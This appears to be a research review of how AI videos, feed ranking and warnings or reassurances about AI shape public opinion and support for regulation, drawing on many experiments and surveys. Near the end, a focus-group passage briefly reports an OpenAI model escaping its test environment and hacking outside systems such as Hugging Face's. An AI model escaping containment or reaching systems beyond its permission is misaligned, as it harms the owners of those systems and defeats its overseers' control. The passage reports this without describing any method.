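Few studies have measured what AI videos say and how many people they reach. The largest, *Memes > Doom*, published in the newsletter Free Systems, analyzed about 25,000 TikTok and YouTube videos from 2026 with more than 2 billion total views. It used language models to sort the videos by stance and topic. Videos that embraced AI outnumbered those that rejected it by about 3 to 1. The table breaks down each side's view counts by topic.

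| Videos that embrace AI | Share of views | Videos that reject AI | Share of views |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI memes and effects | 43% | Theft of creative work | 22% |
| Careers and productivity | 25% | Deepfakes and misinformation | 19% |
| Creative tools | 15% | Job loss | 13% |
| Education | 8% | General dislike of AI | 13% |
| AI companions | 4% | Existential risk | 8% |
| Scientific breakthroughs | 1% | Energy and data centres | 6% |

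If the 3 to 1 ratio also holds for views, existential risk accounts for about 2% of the total and job loss for about 3%. Most of the popular videos had little to do with the arguments that industry-backed groups and AI safety groups pay to promote. They included videos of dancing animals and a creator's account of using ChatGPT to plan a way out of debt. Many of the most popular videos about existential risk were clips of well-known figures, such as the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, or summaries of their views.

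The 3 to 1 ratio is a weak measure of opinion. The analysts searched for videos using words linked to positive or negative views of AI, so other search terms might have given a different ratio. They also counted AI-generated memes as an embrace of AI, although a meme of a dancing panda doesn't show what anyone thinks of the technology. Without memes and effects, the ratio would fall to about 1.7 to 1, again assuming that it holds for views. One reader pointed out that a video with 2 million views would count as positive even if its comments were full of complaints about "AI slop".

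AI-generated videos can also alarm viewers about subjects other than AI. *Examining AI-generated historical narratives and their reception* (2026) found that wars, disasters and other catastrophes were the main starting points for AI-generated history videos on TikTok. A viewer might come away worried about war or fake history, or simply impressed by the pictures.

Studies of narrower subjects also found more enthusiasm than alarm. *AI as We Describe It* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared how five kinds of source discussed health uses of chatbots and similar AI systems between December 2022 and December 2024. The 3,272 TikTok videos and 3,559 YouTube videos in the sample had the most positive tone, and news articles had the most negative.

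But some videos with a positive tone also mentioned risks. About 76% of the YouTube videos mentioned risks to the quality of information, such as false answers from a chatbot, and 31% explained something about how the technology generates its answers. TikTok videos mentioned risks much less often, and only 0.2% explained how the technology works. Length probably accounts for part of this difference, since the median YouTube transcript had 3,228 words and the median TikTok transcript had 228.

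Earlier studies found a similar pattern. *Seeing ChatGPT Through Students' Eyes* (2023) classified 100 leading TikTok videos about ChatGPT in early 2023 and found that 53 promoted it, 18 were mainly entertainment and 12 criticised it. *Rage against the machine?* (Schwarz and Unselt, 2024) found that most of the YouTube videos it studied from 2018 either balanced threats against benefits or presented no threat. None of these studies covers Instagram, so they can't show whether its users see a similar mix.

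### Whether alarming videos reach more people

These counts are weak evidence on whether alarm helps an AI video spread. In the early ChatGPT sample, promotional videos had far more views in total than critical ones, but there were more than four times as many of them. *Exploring Societal Concerns and Perceptions of AI* (2025) found that creative and practical videos tended to get more views, likes and comments. It also found that technical and future-oriented videos tended to come from channels with fewer subscribers, so a video about distant dangers may have a small audience partly because its channel has a small following.

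A much larger study of fear on TikTok concerns food. Shin and Chaudhary (2026), in *Fear Doesn't Go Viral, It Lingers*, classified 97,234 videos about food and nutrition and compared those that call ordinary foods "toxic" or warn people never to eat them with the others. The frightening videos got 62% fewer views, but viewers shared them 1.7 to 2.1 times as often per view. Discussion of them also lasted longer, with 45% of comments posted within a day of upload, compared with 51% for the other videos.

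The extra sharing did not make up for the smaller audience, since a frightening video with 38% as many views as another video and about twice the sharing rate would get only about three quarters as many shares. However, Shin and Chaudhary had no data on creators' follower counts, so the frightening videos may have had fewer views because smaller accounts posted more of them. Frightening claims about food may also interest viewers less than those about AI, which is newer and changes faster.

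If AI videos follow the same pattern, the typical warning reaches fewer people than the typical practical tip, but its viewers share it and argue about it more. Spartz's experience would be compatible with this, because a rare video can get 10 million views even when the average is much lower. Creators would also have a reason to try alarming titles, since one such hit can bring in more viewers than years of ordinary videos.

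### Switching ranking on and off

Unlike view counts, a field experiment can show whether feed ranking changes opinions. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid 4,965 active US users of X to use either the ranked feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. The chronological feed showed only posts from accounts the person followed, newest first.

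Before the experiment, 1,206 participants had used the chronological feed and 3,759 the ranked one. The researchers randomly assigned people from both groups, so they could measure the effect of switching ranking on separately from that of switching it off. The table shows the changes in percentage points, compared with similar people who kept their usual feed.

| Outcome | Ranking switched on | Ranking switched off |
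| --- | --- | --- |
| Prioritised issues important to Republicans | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Called the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Did not have a positive view of Ukraine's president | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the changes in the "switched on" column are larger than chance would easily explain, and none of those in the "switched off" column are. On an index of all the policy and current-events questions, switching ranking on moved people 0.12 SD toward conservative views, or about 6 percentage points by the rough conversion that Hewitt and colleagues used for votes. The range of uncertainty is wide, from 0.04 to 0.21 SD, because the estimate depends on only 1,206 people. Switching ranking off moved the index by 0.02 SD, which is indistinguishable from zero.

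These are intention-to-treat effects, and about 85% of participants said they had mostly or always used their assigned feed. The shift came mainly from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views barely changed. Neither switch affected which party people identified with or how they felt about the other party.

Conservative posts were about 20% more common in the ranked feed than in the chronological one, and posts from political activists were 27% more common, while posts from news organisations were 58% less common. Because these differences occurred together, the move to the right could have come from more conservative posts, fewer news posts or both.

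### Why an earlier study found no effect

A similar experiment on Facebook and Instagram found no change in political attitudes. Before the 2020 US election, Guess and colleagues (2023) switched randomly chosen users from the ranked feed to a chronological one for three months. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that these users spent less time on the two platforms and, on Facebook, saw almost 50% less uncivil content. Yet their polarisation, political knowledge and turnout were about the same as those of people who kept the ranked feed. Two related experiments, one removing reshared posts and the other cutting posts from like-minded sources by about a third, also found no effect on political attitudes.

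These results may differ from those from X because people keep following accounts they found through a ranked feed. Suppose a ranked feed has led someone to follow 20 political accounts over several years. After switching to a chronological feed, that person still follows all 20, so much of the ranking's influence remains. Someone who switches from a chronological feed to a ranked one sees unfamiliar accounts and may start following some of them.

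Gauthier and colleagues found evidence for this. Switching ranking on made people more likely to follow conservative activists, but switching it off had no clear effect on whom they followed. People followed enough new accounts that the share of posts from conservative accounts would have been 9 percentage points higher even if they had returned to the chronological feed. The idea could also explain why some experiments found political effects when people left Facebook entirely, since leaving removes both the ranking and the accounts they follow.

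This explanation is an inference, because Gauthier and colleagues never turned ranking on and then off again for the same person. The rise in people following a conservative account was also smaller than some of the changes in opinion, so posts that the ranking supplied directly probably mattered too. People who had chosen a chronological feed were, on average, older and more educated than those who had kept the default, and used X more for news, so they may react differently. The results held when the researchers adjusted for such differences, but they could not adjust for traits they had not measured, such as a wish to control one's own feed.

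The two experiments' results also conflict less than the headline findings suggest. Neither experiment found an effect on polarisation, and the change on X was in views about current issues, which are usually less settled than feelings about the parties. Meta's users with a chronological feed also spent more time on TikTok and YouTube, so they partly replaced one ranked feed with another. Differences between the platforms and between 2020 and 2023 could explain the remaining difference in results.

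### Moving hostile posts and unfollowing accounts

Researchers can change people's feelings by moving selected posts, without switching ranking off. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, asked 1,256 X users to install a browser extension that reordered their ranked feed. A language model identified political posts that expressed antidemocratic attitudes or hostility to the other party. For a week after a three-day baseline, the extension either pushed these posts far down the feed or added more of them.

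Participants who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100, and those who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues equate each change with at least three years of the long-term trend in American polarisation. That comparison makes the effects sound more durable than the evidence allows, because the final survey took place the day after the experiment. Anger rose or fell by about 5 points on a 100-point scale while people used the feed, but the final survey showed no clear effect on emotions.

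Reducing hostile posts had an effect here, whereas switching to a chronological feed had none on X or Meta's platforms. One likely reason is that the extension moved hostile posts down even if they came from accounts the user followed, while a chronological feed leaves those posts in place. About 74% of participants said they noticed no effect on their experience, so they are less likely to have adjusted their answers to please the researchers.

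*Unfollowing hyperpartisan social media influencers durably reduces out-party animosity* tests the effect of follows more directly, in two field experiments with 494 and 1,133 people. The researchers paid X users to unfollow highly partisan influencers. Feelings towards the other party improved by 23.5% compared with a control group, and the effect lasted at least six months. That figure is a percentage of the control group's score, so the improvement may be smaller than it sounds. If the control group averaged 20 on a 100-degree scale, the improvement would be 4.7 degrees.

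Even so, six months is much longer than most persuasion effects last. The effect probably lasted because someone who unfollows an account sees fewer of its posts from then on. The result supports the idea that much of a feed's long-term influence comes from changing which accounts people follow.

### What the experiments imply for AI content

All of these experiments tested political content, and none included questions about AI. X and Facebook also differ from TikTok, where short video dominates and people rely less on accounts they follow. The 2020 study included Instagram, but it changed the order of the whole feed and did not test short videos separately.

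The finding that most plausibly applies to AI is that feed ranking can change opinions people don't hold firmly. Ranking on X affected users' views of the war in Ukraine but not their party loyalty. Opinions on AI are probably closer to views of the war, since they are less tied to party.

Ranking might also affect how much priority people give AI as an issue. The ranked feed on X made people more likely to prioritise issues such as inflation, immigration and crime, whereas following creators had no clear effect of this kind in Chmel's experiment. A similar effect for AI would help AI safety groups a lot, because so few voters put AI among their top issues. But inflation and crime were already prominent political issues in 2023, and it may be easier to make people prioritise a familiar issue than a new one.

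The effect could easily be smaller for AI. About half the posts in the feeds that Gauthier and colleagues collected were political. AI videos probably take up a much smaller share of most people's feeds, so ranking them differently would change less of what users see.

It is unknown whether feed ranking makes users more or less worried about AI, if it affects them at all. X's ranking favoured conservative posts, but no study has compared the AI videos in a ranked feed with those in an unranked one. *Memes > Doom* suggests that people mostly see playful or practical videos, which might make AI seem normal and useful. Yet worry has grown fastest among adults under 30, who watch the most short video. The playful videos may add to that worry by annoying people who dislike seeing AI-generated content everywhere, though the growth could have other causes.

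The findings on follows give sponsors a reason to care about new followers as well as views. The ranking system has to select a one-off video for each person's feed, and the video's influence may end when they scroll on. If it persuades 1,000 people to follow a creator who posts about AI every week, they could see dozens more videos over the next year at no extra cost to the sponsor. That favours programmes such as the Frame Fellowship over single paid posts, as long as the creators keep covering AI after the funding ends.

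## What warnings and reassurances about AI do to the people who see them

Warnings about AI make people more worried and, to a lesser extent, more supportive of regulation. Reassurances make people more optimistic, but they did not clearly reduce support for regulation in the two experiments that tested this most directly. Researchers know much less about whether either kind of message changes what people do. Almost all the tests used headlines or articles instead of short videos, and researchers usually questioned people within minutes of showing them the message.

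### Headlines about catastrophe

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports the largest test, three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and the United Kingdom between February and June 2024. A control group saw no headlines. Everyone else saw five headlines, with their opening lines, on one randomly chosen theme: AI catastrophe, present harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. To keep the style the same, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines to sound like the New York Times.

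People who saw the catastrophe headlines rated AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe. On a five-point scale, their ratings were 0.28 points higher in the first experiment and 0.25 points higher in the third, or 6–7% of the scale's range. On a ten-point scale in the third experiment, their ratings were 0.31 points higher, but this difference was no longer statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for the large number of hypotheses they were testing.

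The experiment also tested the distraction hypothesis, the claim that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI already does. A 2023 editorial in the journal *Nature*, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, urged people to "[s]top talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". If the claim holds for individual readers, people who saw the catastrophe headlines should have rated present harms as less serious. The table shows how their ratings of present harms differed from the control group's.

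| Rating of present harms | Experiment | Difference | Significant after adjustment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | First | +0.18 | Yes |
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | Third | +0.12 | No |
| AI's capability to cause them (1–10) | Third | +0.14 | No |
| Likelihood within ten years (1–10) | Second | +0.36 | No |
| Likelihood within ten years (1–10) | Third | +0.07 | No |
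| Impact if they happen (1–10) | Second | −0.42 | Just misses |
| Impact if they happen (1–10) | Third | +0.11 | No |

Only one of the seven results suggests distraction, and the larger third experiment didn't reproduce it. By a rough calculation from the published figures, the third experiment rules out a fall of more than about 0.2 points on that question. Whichever headlines people saw, they considered present harms more likely than catastrophe. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes concludes that talking about distant dangers doesn't necessarily make people pay less attention to current ones.

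Warnings could still distract institutions. A survey respondent can rate both dangers 9 out of 10, but a regulator with a small staff has to choose which to work on. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on human-like AI, accepts that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open whether warnings divert funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

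*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions whether talk of extinction caused the things critics blame on it. For example, investment in AI and worry about extinction grew at about the same time, but the release of ChatGPT could explain both. The paper accepts that a message could cause some distraction if it is very abstract, covers only systems that don't exist yet and explicitly plays down current harms.

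An AI safety group that pays for a video about extinction therefore has little reason to fear that viewers will stop caring about bias or job loss. But Hoes and Gilardi's article focuses on how people rate AI's risks and benefits, so it is evidence about worry, not about support for rules or willingness to act.

### Articles about everyday benefits and harms

In May 2024 a team of American researchers tested longer messages on about 3,000 people. One group read a mock news article of about 400 words on AI's benefits for health care, jobs, public safety and education. Another read an article of similar length on its risks in the same areas, and a control group read only a one-sentence definition of AI. The table shows how the first two groups differed from the control group on seven-point scales.

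| Outcome | Benefits article | Risks article |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expects AI to have a positive effect on jobs, health care and other areas of life | +0.40 | −0.80 |
| Supports further development of AI | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| Considers federal regulation important | No clear change | +0.21 |
| Wants scientists to understand all the problems before releasing more AI | No clear change | +0.31 |

The warning changed people's expectations twice as much as the reassurance did, and only the warning changed their views on regulation. An advertiser should expect smaller effects. The researchers removed people who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, which left unusually patient readers, whereas a sponsored video's audience includes people who scroll past it. The control group had no article to skip, so this rule removed no one from it.

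Shorter messages seem to have less effect. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) tested messages of a single sentence. Support for developing AI was 58% among people who read no such message, 59% among those who read that AI could improve lives, and 55% among those who read that it could "spell the end of humanity". A short advertisement is closer in length to these messages than to a 400-word article. However, the experiment took place before ChatGPT existed, when AI probably seemed a more remote subject.

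Build American AI has been trying to reassure people about data centres, so energy use is the subject closest to the industry's recent advertising. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to read that AI reduces energy use, to read that its energy use rivals that of whole countries, or to read nothing. Respondents answered on scales from −100 to 100.

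| Outcome | Reassurance | Warning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expects AI to be good for the environment | +20.5 | −29.4 |
| Supports stricter environmental regulation of AI companies | −4.2 (not significant) | +5.4 |
| Supports subsidies for AI-controlled heating and cooling | +15.4 | −6.3 |
| Intends to use AI in future | −0.6 (not significant) | −9.3 |

Both messages changed beliefs about the environment roughly five times as much as they changed support for regulation. The paper's abstract lists lower support for regulation among the effects of the reassurance, but the combined estimate is not statistically significant. The reassurance had a clear effect only when it was attributed to a news outlet, not when it was attributed to a scientist. People who read no message already leaned towards regulation, with an average of about 42, so even if the 4.2-point fall is real, the reassured group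 still clearly favoured stricter rules.

Subsidies were different, probably because both the reassuring text and the subsidy question were about energy-efficient buildings. A specific reassurance may win support for a closely related policy without making people want less regulation in general. If so, it would help a company seeking permission for one project more than an industry-backed group seeking lighter regulation everywhere.

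The warning also changed views on other subjects. People who read the warning about AI's energy use became 10.5 points more pessimistic about what AI would do to humanity, while the reassurance had no clear effect on that question. The two texts were not exact opposites, though. The warning discussed AI technology in general, which gave readers more reason to apply it to other subjects, so the result doesn't show that bad news about AI always persuades more than good news.

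It made almost no difference whether the text came from a scientist or a journalist. But readers didn't know either one personally, so a creator viewers have followed for years could still matter more.

Other tests of reassurance have had mixed results. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) describes two experiments in which messages about agreement among scientists raised support for AI. In Germany, an article stressing progress made readers trust AI more than one stressing risk, according to *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication*. When people talked to a chatbot instead of reading an article, the framing appeared to affect their views only indirectly, by reducing fear.

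*Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence* reports that rewriting arguments to appeal to conservative values failed to make conservatives less averse to AI. The researchers suggest that such arguments might work if they came from trusted conservative sources instead of university researchers. A campaign that pays conservative creators in effect relies on this possibility.

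### Fear, hope and support for rules

People can become more frightened of AI without becoming much keener on regulating it. A master's student at Oxford ran an experiment with 1,200 Americans, comparing a control group with readers of three articles. All three articles explained that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe if people misused it or lost control of it. The fearful article covered only the danger, the hopeful one emphasised promising ways to reduce it, and the mixed one moved from fear to hope.

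The fearful article raised people's assessment of the risk the most. Among its readers, 9% gave existential risk the highest rating, compared with 2% of the control group, and the share who gave it the lowest rating was about two thirds smaller than in the control group. The article also raised support for a six-month pause in some AI development the most.

It had no such advantage on regulation. All three articles increased support for a federal agency that would regulate AI as the US government regulates medicines, and the differences between them could be due to chance. If anything, the hopeful article did slightly better. Both the fearful and the hopeful article slightly strengthened people's intentions to read more about AI risk and discuss it with others in the next six months. The student did not test whether people did either.

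The student's explanation is that readers found the hopeful article more credible and came away more confident that regulation would work. This is plausible, since people have little reason to support a law they expect to fail. But the experiment randomly assigned only the articles, and people who already favoured regulation may have rated it as more effective. The experiment also used only one article of each type, so another difference between the texts could explain the results. The student warned that the study tested too many things without strong hypotheses.

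Surveys show that worried people want stricter rules. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI. Proposals that put safety first had a 12-point advantage over those that put innovation first, and the preference was stronger among people who saw AI as risky. However, they did not show anyone a warning, so the result can't prove that making people more worried would strengthen this preference.

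Their result also suggests that the industry's task is difficult. Every respondent read a balanced account of AI's benefits and risks before choosing, and on average they still preferred safety. The United States had one of the strongest preferences for safety, while China's was too weak to distinguish from chance.

### A warning that changed beliefs but not spending

Most experiments on AI messages rely on what people say they would do, but Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2026) used real money in *Social dynamics of AI adoption in parents' educational decisions*. In their first experiment, 993 American parents of teenagers read that AI improves students' performance on writing and language tasks while they use it. About half also read a warning that high school students with access to AI had later scored nearly 20% lower on a quantitative reasoning test taken without it.

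The parents then named the most they would pay for a three-month AI subscription, worth $60, for their child. Parents who named more than a randomly drawn sum of money got the subscription, and the others got that sum, so it was in their interest to answer honestly.

The warning made parents' beliefs about AI's effect on thinking skills 0.43 standard deviations more negative, which is a large change for a few sentences. It also raised the share of parents who would prefer that no student used AI from 44% to 57%, but it had almost no effect on what parents would pay.

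Bursztyn and colleagues explain this as a race in which no parent wants to be the first to stop. Parents would pay over 60% more if 80% of other teenagers used AI than if 20% did. A parent who fears their child will fall behind can sensibly buy the subscription while wishing nobody had it. In a later experiment, a stronger warning lowered what parents would pay, but they still offered more when they thought other teenagers were using AI.

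Rising use of chatbots is weak evidence that warnings have failed. People may keep using AI at work or school because everyone else does, while still supporting a rule that would apply to everyone. AI safety groups that want new laws may not need to persuade anyone to stop using AI.

The 13-point rise in support for banning students from using AI is much larger than the effect of a typical political ad, but the comparison favors the warning because the warning and the question were both about students. A general warning about AI would probably have less effect on opinions about any particular ban. Supporting the ban also cost parents nothing, while the subscription involved money.

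Warnings may change behaviour more when they concern a task someone is about to do. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports that such warnings made people less likely to adopt an AI system's bias after working with it.

### Seeing both sides

In a ranked feed, someone may see a warning about job loss and then an ad about AI creating jobs. Experiments rarely reproduce this, because most show each person only one side.

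Bursztyn's experiment comes closer, since the parents who read the warning had also read about a benefit. They ended up believing that AI harms thinking skills, while those who read only about the benefit still believed that it helps. But the comparison was uneven, because the benefit was a vague statement about writing, while the warning included a striking number and explained how relying on AI might weaken students' skills.

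In the 2024 experiment with mock news articles, the warning had twice the effect on expectations that the reassuring article did. If the effects simply added up, someone who read both would end up more pessimistic. Real effects may not add up this way, and the researchers named direct tests of competing messages as a priority for future work.

Engagious, a messaging research firm, tested scripts for both sides of the AI debate in focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women in July and August 2026. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes an optimistic script that failed to persuade participants. They doubted its claims about health, food production and the economy, and they didn't believe that AI would solve its own energy problems or be an "infinitely patient tutor" for children.

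These results don't rule out that optimism can work. Engagious considered many of the script's arguments weak, and it was looking for a persuasive case for safety rules.

SM4 asked creators to argue that America must beat China, and this argument also got a mixed reception. Conservatives were more worried than liberals about China getting advanced chips and using them against the United States. Some conservative men feared that if America regulated itself, nothing would make China do the same. But most of these men supported a binding international agreement, which is not the conclusion an industry campaign for light regulation is meant to produce.

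Fear of China can lead people to support faster development, tighter export controls or a treaty. Researchers could test this by showing people the same video with and without the lines about China, then asking about each policy separately. Asking only whether America should lead in AI would not distinguish between support for these policies.

### Human-like language

Critics of AI coverage often object to describing machines as if they had human abilities. They argue that anthropomorphic words such as "think" exaggerate what AI can do and distort public debate. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested whether such wording influences readers.

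Between January and May 2026, researchers gave 718 people seven or eight pages about either large language models (the technology behind chatbots) or recommendation systems. Each text had two versions. One version of the language model text said nobody fully understands "how they think and make the decisions they do", while the other referred to "the mechanisms behind them".

The wording made little or no difference. When Hou and colleagues combined the results for the two technologies, the evidence favoured no meaningful effect on 12 of 13 outcomes, including fear of losing control of AI and views of its effect on society. The evidence was unclear on the remaining outcome, whether people expect AI to match human teachers. Repeated exposure over months could still matter, but a sponsor probably gains little by changing a few verbs in one script.

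Another 97 people read unedited articles about catastrophic risks. Afterwards they viewed AI's effect on society more negatively and had less confidence in safety testing. There was no clear evidence that they became more worried about losing control of AI, which is surprising given the articles' subject.

That part of the study is much weaker than the comparison of wordings, because it compares people's answers only with their own earlier ones. The questions about safety testing also differed before and after reading, so the changes in those answers may partly reflect the new questions. The change in views of AI's effect on society is more convincing, since that question was the same both times.

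### Video against text

Existential Risk Observatory, a group that tries to raise awareness of extinction risks, showed articles or videos about AI to 500 Americans and Dutch people. It estimates in its *Paper Summary* that the videos raised awareness by 4.8 points more than the articles did. This supports many campaigners' assumption that video persuades people more than writing does. But the videos and articles came from different outlets and featured different speakers, so the format may not have caused the difference.

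Wittenberg and colleagues ran a fairer test in 2021 with 72 political clips and 7,609 Americans. They showed some people a video and others its transcript. People who watched a video were more likely to believe that the event it showed had happened, but videos changed attitudes only slightly more than transcripts did.

The clips weren't about AI, but the result suggests that findings from written warnings are a reasonable guide to what the same words would do in a video. Those findings are not much use for estimating how many people will pay attention, because participants read a transcript as part of the task, and hardly anyone would read one on TikTok. Video's main advantage for a sponsor may be that people choose to watch it.

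Video could also matter more when a warning depends on a real event. A recording of an AI system misbehaving might convince someone who would doubt a written description.

### Before-and-after tests of extinction warnings

Several research teams have asked people about human extinction from AI, shown them a warning and asked again. These tests had no control group, so they can't show whether the warning persuaded people or whether people gave the answer the researchers seemed to want.

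The Observatory's 500 participants put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a century at 13.5% on average before seeing the warnings and 20.3% afterwards. About 40% ranked AI higher among possible causes of extinction or named it for the first time. The method could overstate the warnings' success, because the Observatory classed people either as more aware or as showing "no effect". One reader pointed out that anyone whose estimate fell was counted under "no effect".

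In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory repeated the test with 350 Americans, 50 for each of seven news items.

| News item | Trusted the outlet | Rise in average extinction estimate | Rise in concern (0–10) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Time* article by Eliezer Yudkowsky | Over 80% | 11 points | 1.3 |
| CNN video | Over 80% | 9 points | 1.5 |
| CNBC video | Over 80% | 9 points | 1.3 |
| *The Economist* | Over 80% | About 8 points | 1.5 |
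| Fox News video | 62% | About 8 points | 0.7 |
| *Time* article by Barten and Yampolskiy | Over 80% | About 4 points | 1.3 |
| Fox News article | 55% | About 4 points | 0.9 |

The Observatory suggests that trusted outlets are more persuasive. The concern scores fit this, but the extinction estimates don't fit it well. *Time* is a trusted outlet, yet one of its two articles had nearly three times the effect of the other. The Fox News video had about as much effect as *The Economist*. With only 50 people for each item, many of these differences could be due to chance.

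*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports surveys of people before and after they attended a March 2026 discussion at Harvard of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares, who co-wrote both the book and the study, gave a 13-minute talk. Kestin then raised counterarguments in a conversation of about 35 minutes, which was followed by questions. Of the roughly 180 people there, 89 completed both surveys.

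Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly severe rose by about 6 points, and 61% of people gave the same answer both times. The median rose more, from 50% to 70%, but this exaggerates the change. People chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, so the median could only jump from the middle of one range to the middle of the next.

People who had heard only a little about the subject changed their minds most. Nine of these 15 people raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it. The experts may have found the counterarguments more persuasive, but two people are too few to establish a pattern.

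The people at the event were far from typical, since 93% already agreed before the talk that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll. When giving their estimates, they also had to assume that AI companies would face little outside interference, which probably made the estimates higher. The event can show that newcomers who chose to spend an hour on the subject became more worried, but it is a poor guide to how a video affects a stranger.

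Wilson's *Effective AI Outreach* has an even weaker design, because Wilson didn't ask for participants' opinions beforehand and 20 of the 100 were friends and family. Each participant read one of four short explanations of AI risk and then said whether it had changed their views. After about three minutes, 79% said they were more concerned and 81% said they were more supportive of federal regulation. A story about humans gradually losing control scored highest, but the differences between the four texts could easily be due to chance.

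### How long the effects last

Hoes and Gilardi, Brodeur and colleagues, and the Oxford student all measured opinions soon after people read the messages. The Observatory also didn't check how long the effects it found lasted, although it cites earlier research in which about half of an effect tended to persist.

That may be optimistic. Most of the effect of Governor Perry's television ads faded in about a week, and the shift in policy views among Chmel's participants had disappeared by January. Changes in views on AI might last longer because those views are less tied to party, or fade faster because people rarely think about the subject.

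Events may have more lasting effects than single messages, because people keep hearing about them. In December 2022, about 7% of the Observatory's participants named AI as a likely cause of extinction before seeing any warning. In April 2023, about 12% did. The Observatory suggests that news coverage of ChatGPT explains the rise, though the two groups contained different people, which could explain some of it.

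### Whether to warn about extinction or everyday harms

AI safety groups disagree about whether their campaigns should stress extinction or harms that people can already see. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that they should stress everyday harms. Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, the nonprofit that found that people worried less about existential risk than about job loss.

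Warnings about AI may fail partly for psychological reasons. Reminders of death make people defensive, so they may dismiss a message about everyone dying. People also tend to underestimate exponential growth, which makes predictions of rapid AI progress sound unrealistic. And they engage more easily with information that relates to their own lives, but nobody has experienced an AI takeover.

Trippenbach and colleagues add that three years of prominent warnings have not produced a mass movement. Online searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low throughout. Searches for "AI regulation" were also close to zero until August 2025, when they rose after news reports about suicides linked to chatbots.

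An October 2025 survey of 1,063 Americans directly tested 18 messages about AI, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 questions, respondents picked the most and least compelling of four messages. Messages about jobs did best overall, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk came last overall but ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

The survey shows which messages people prefer, but it had no control group, so it can't show how much any of them changes opinion. Even the lowest-ranked message might make people more worried than no message at all, and experiments with control groups suggest that it would. Catastrophe headlines raised concern in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, and the fearful article in the Oxford experiment also raised support for regulation and a pause. These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that much of the population may be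 incapable of engaging with the idea of extinction.

The argument from history is also weaker than it looks, because job loss has been in the news for just as long and hasn't produced a mass movement either. In Trippenbach's own focus groups, people cared a lot about jobs but rarely connected the risk to politics, because many saw retraining as their own responsibility. A message about jobs may worry people more while giving them less reason to contact a politician.

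Some campaigners defend talking about extinction on principle, arguing that people have a right to know about the danger and can handle the emotions it causes, and that campaigners shouldn't decide for others what is good for them to hear. This is a reason to be open about extinction even if other messages attract more support, but it isn't evidence that talking about extinction works.

A campaign about jobs also risks winning only policies about jobs. Someone worried about unemployment may want retraining or compensation, which would do nothing to keep an advanced system under human control. Trippenbach and colleagues expect everyday concerns to make AI a more important political issue and so create demand for broader safeguards. That is possible, but their survey didn't test it.

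Engagious combined the two approaches in a script that began with present problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, then moved on to catastrophe. In the first round, the script supported the warning about catastrophe with quotes from Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

For the second round, Engagious replaced those quotations with a real incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Most participants hadn't heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that warnings about future dangers no longer seemed like scaremongering to them. The new script also acknowledged that the risk sounds like science fiction and dropped an argument that had worked badly, so the incident may not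 fully explain the change.

The focus groups also suggest that campaigners may not have to settle the argument about AI's dangers to win support for safeguards. In the first round, participants backed six specific policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe, including government testing of AI systems, compulsory incident reporting and an emergency "kill switch". Conservatives were wary of "more regulation" in general but more open to particular measures, which suggests that proposing a specific rule may matter more than deciding which danger to put first.

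## How the promotion of AI products affects willingness to use them

A company that sells a chatbot can persuade people to use it without easing their worries about AI, since many people who worry about AI already use it. Companies spend far more on ads for AI products than political groups spend on AI policy campaigns, but much less is known about the effects of the product ads. AI companies can test ads on their own customers and have little reason to publish the results. There seems to be no public experiment in which researchers showed real AI ads to a random group of people and then counted how many used the product.

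### Television and the 2026 Super Bowl

Five large AI companies spent about $266 million on national television ads between 1 January and 20 April 2026, according to iSpot figures in Marketing Brew (2026). That is more than three times what AI super PACs spent on the midterms.

| Company | 2025 | 1 January–20 April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google | $190.5m | $81.7m |
| OpenAI | $65.5m | $64.9m |
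| Meta | $65.7m | $64.2m |
| Microsoft | $61.1m | $34.4m |
| Anthropic | $16.5m | $21.1m |

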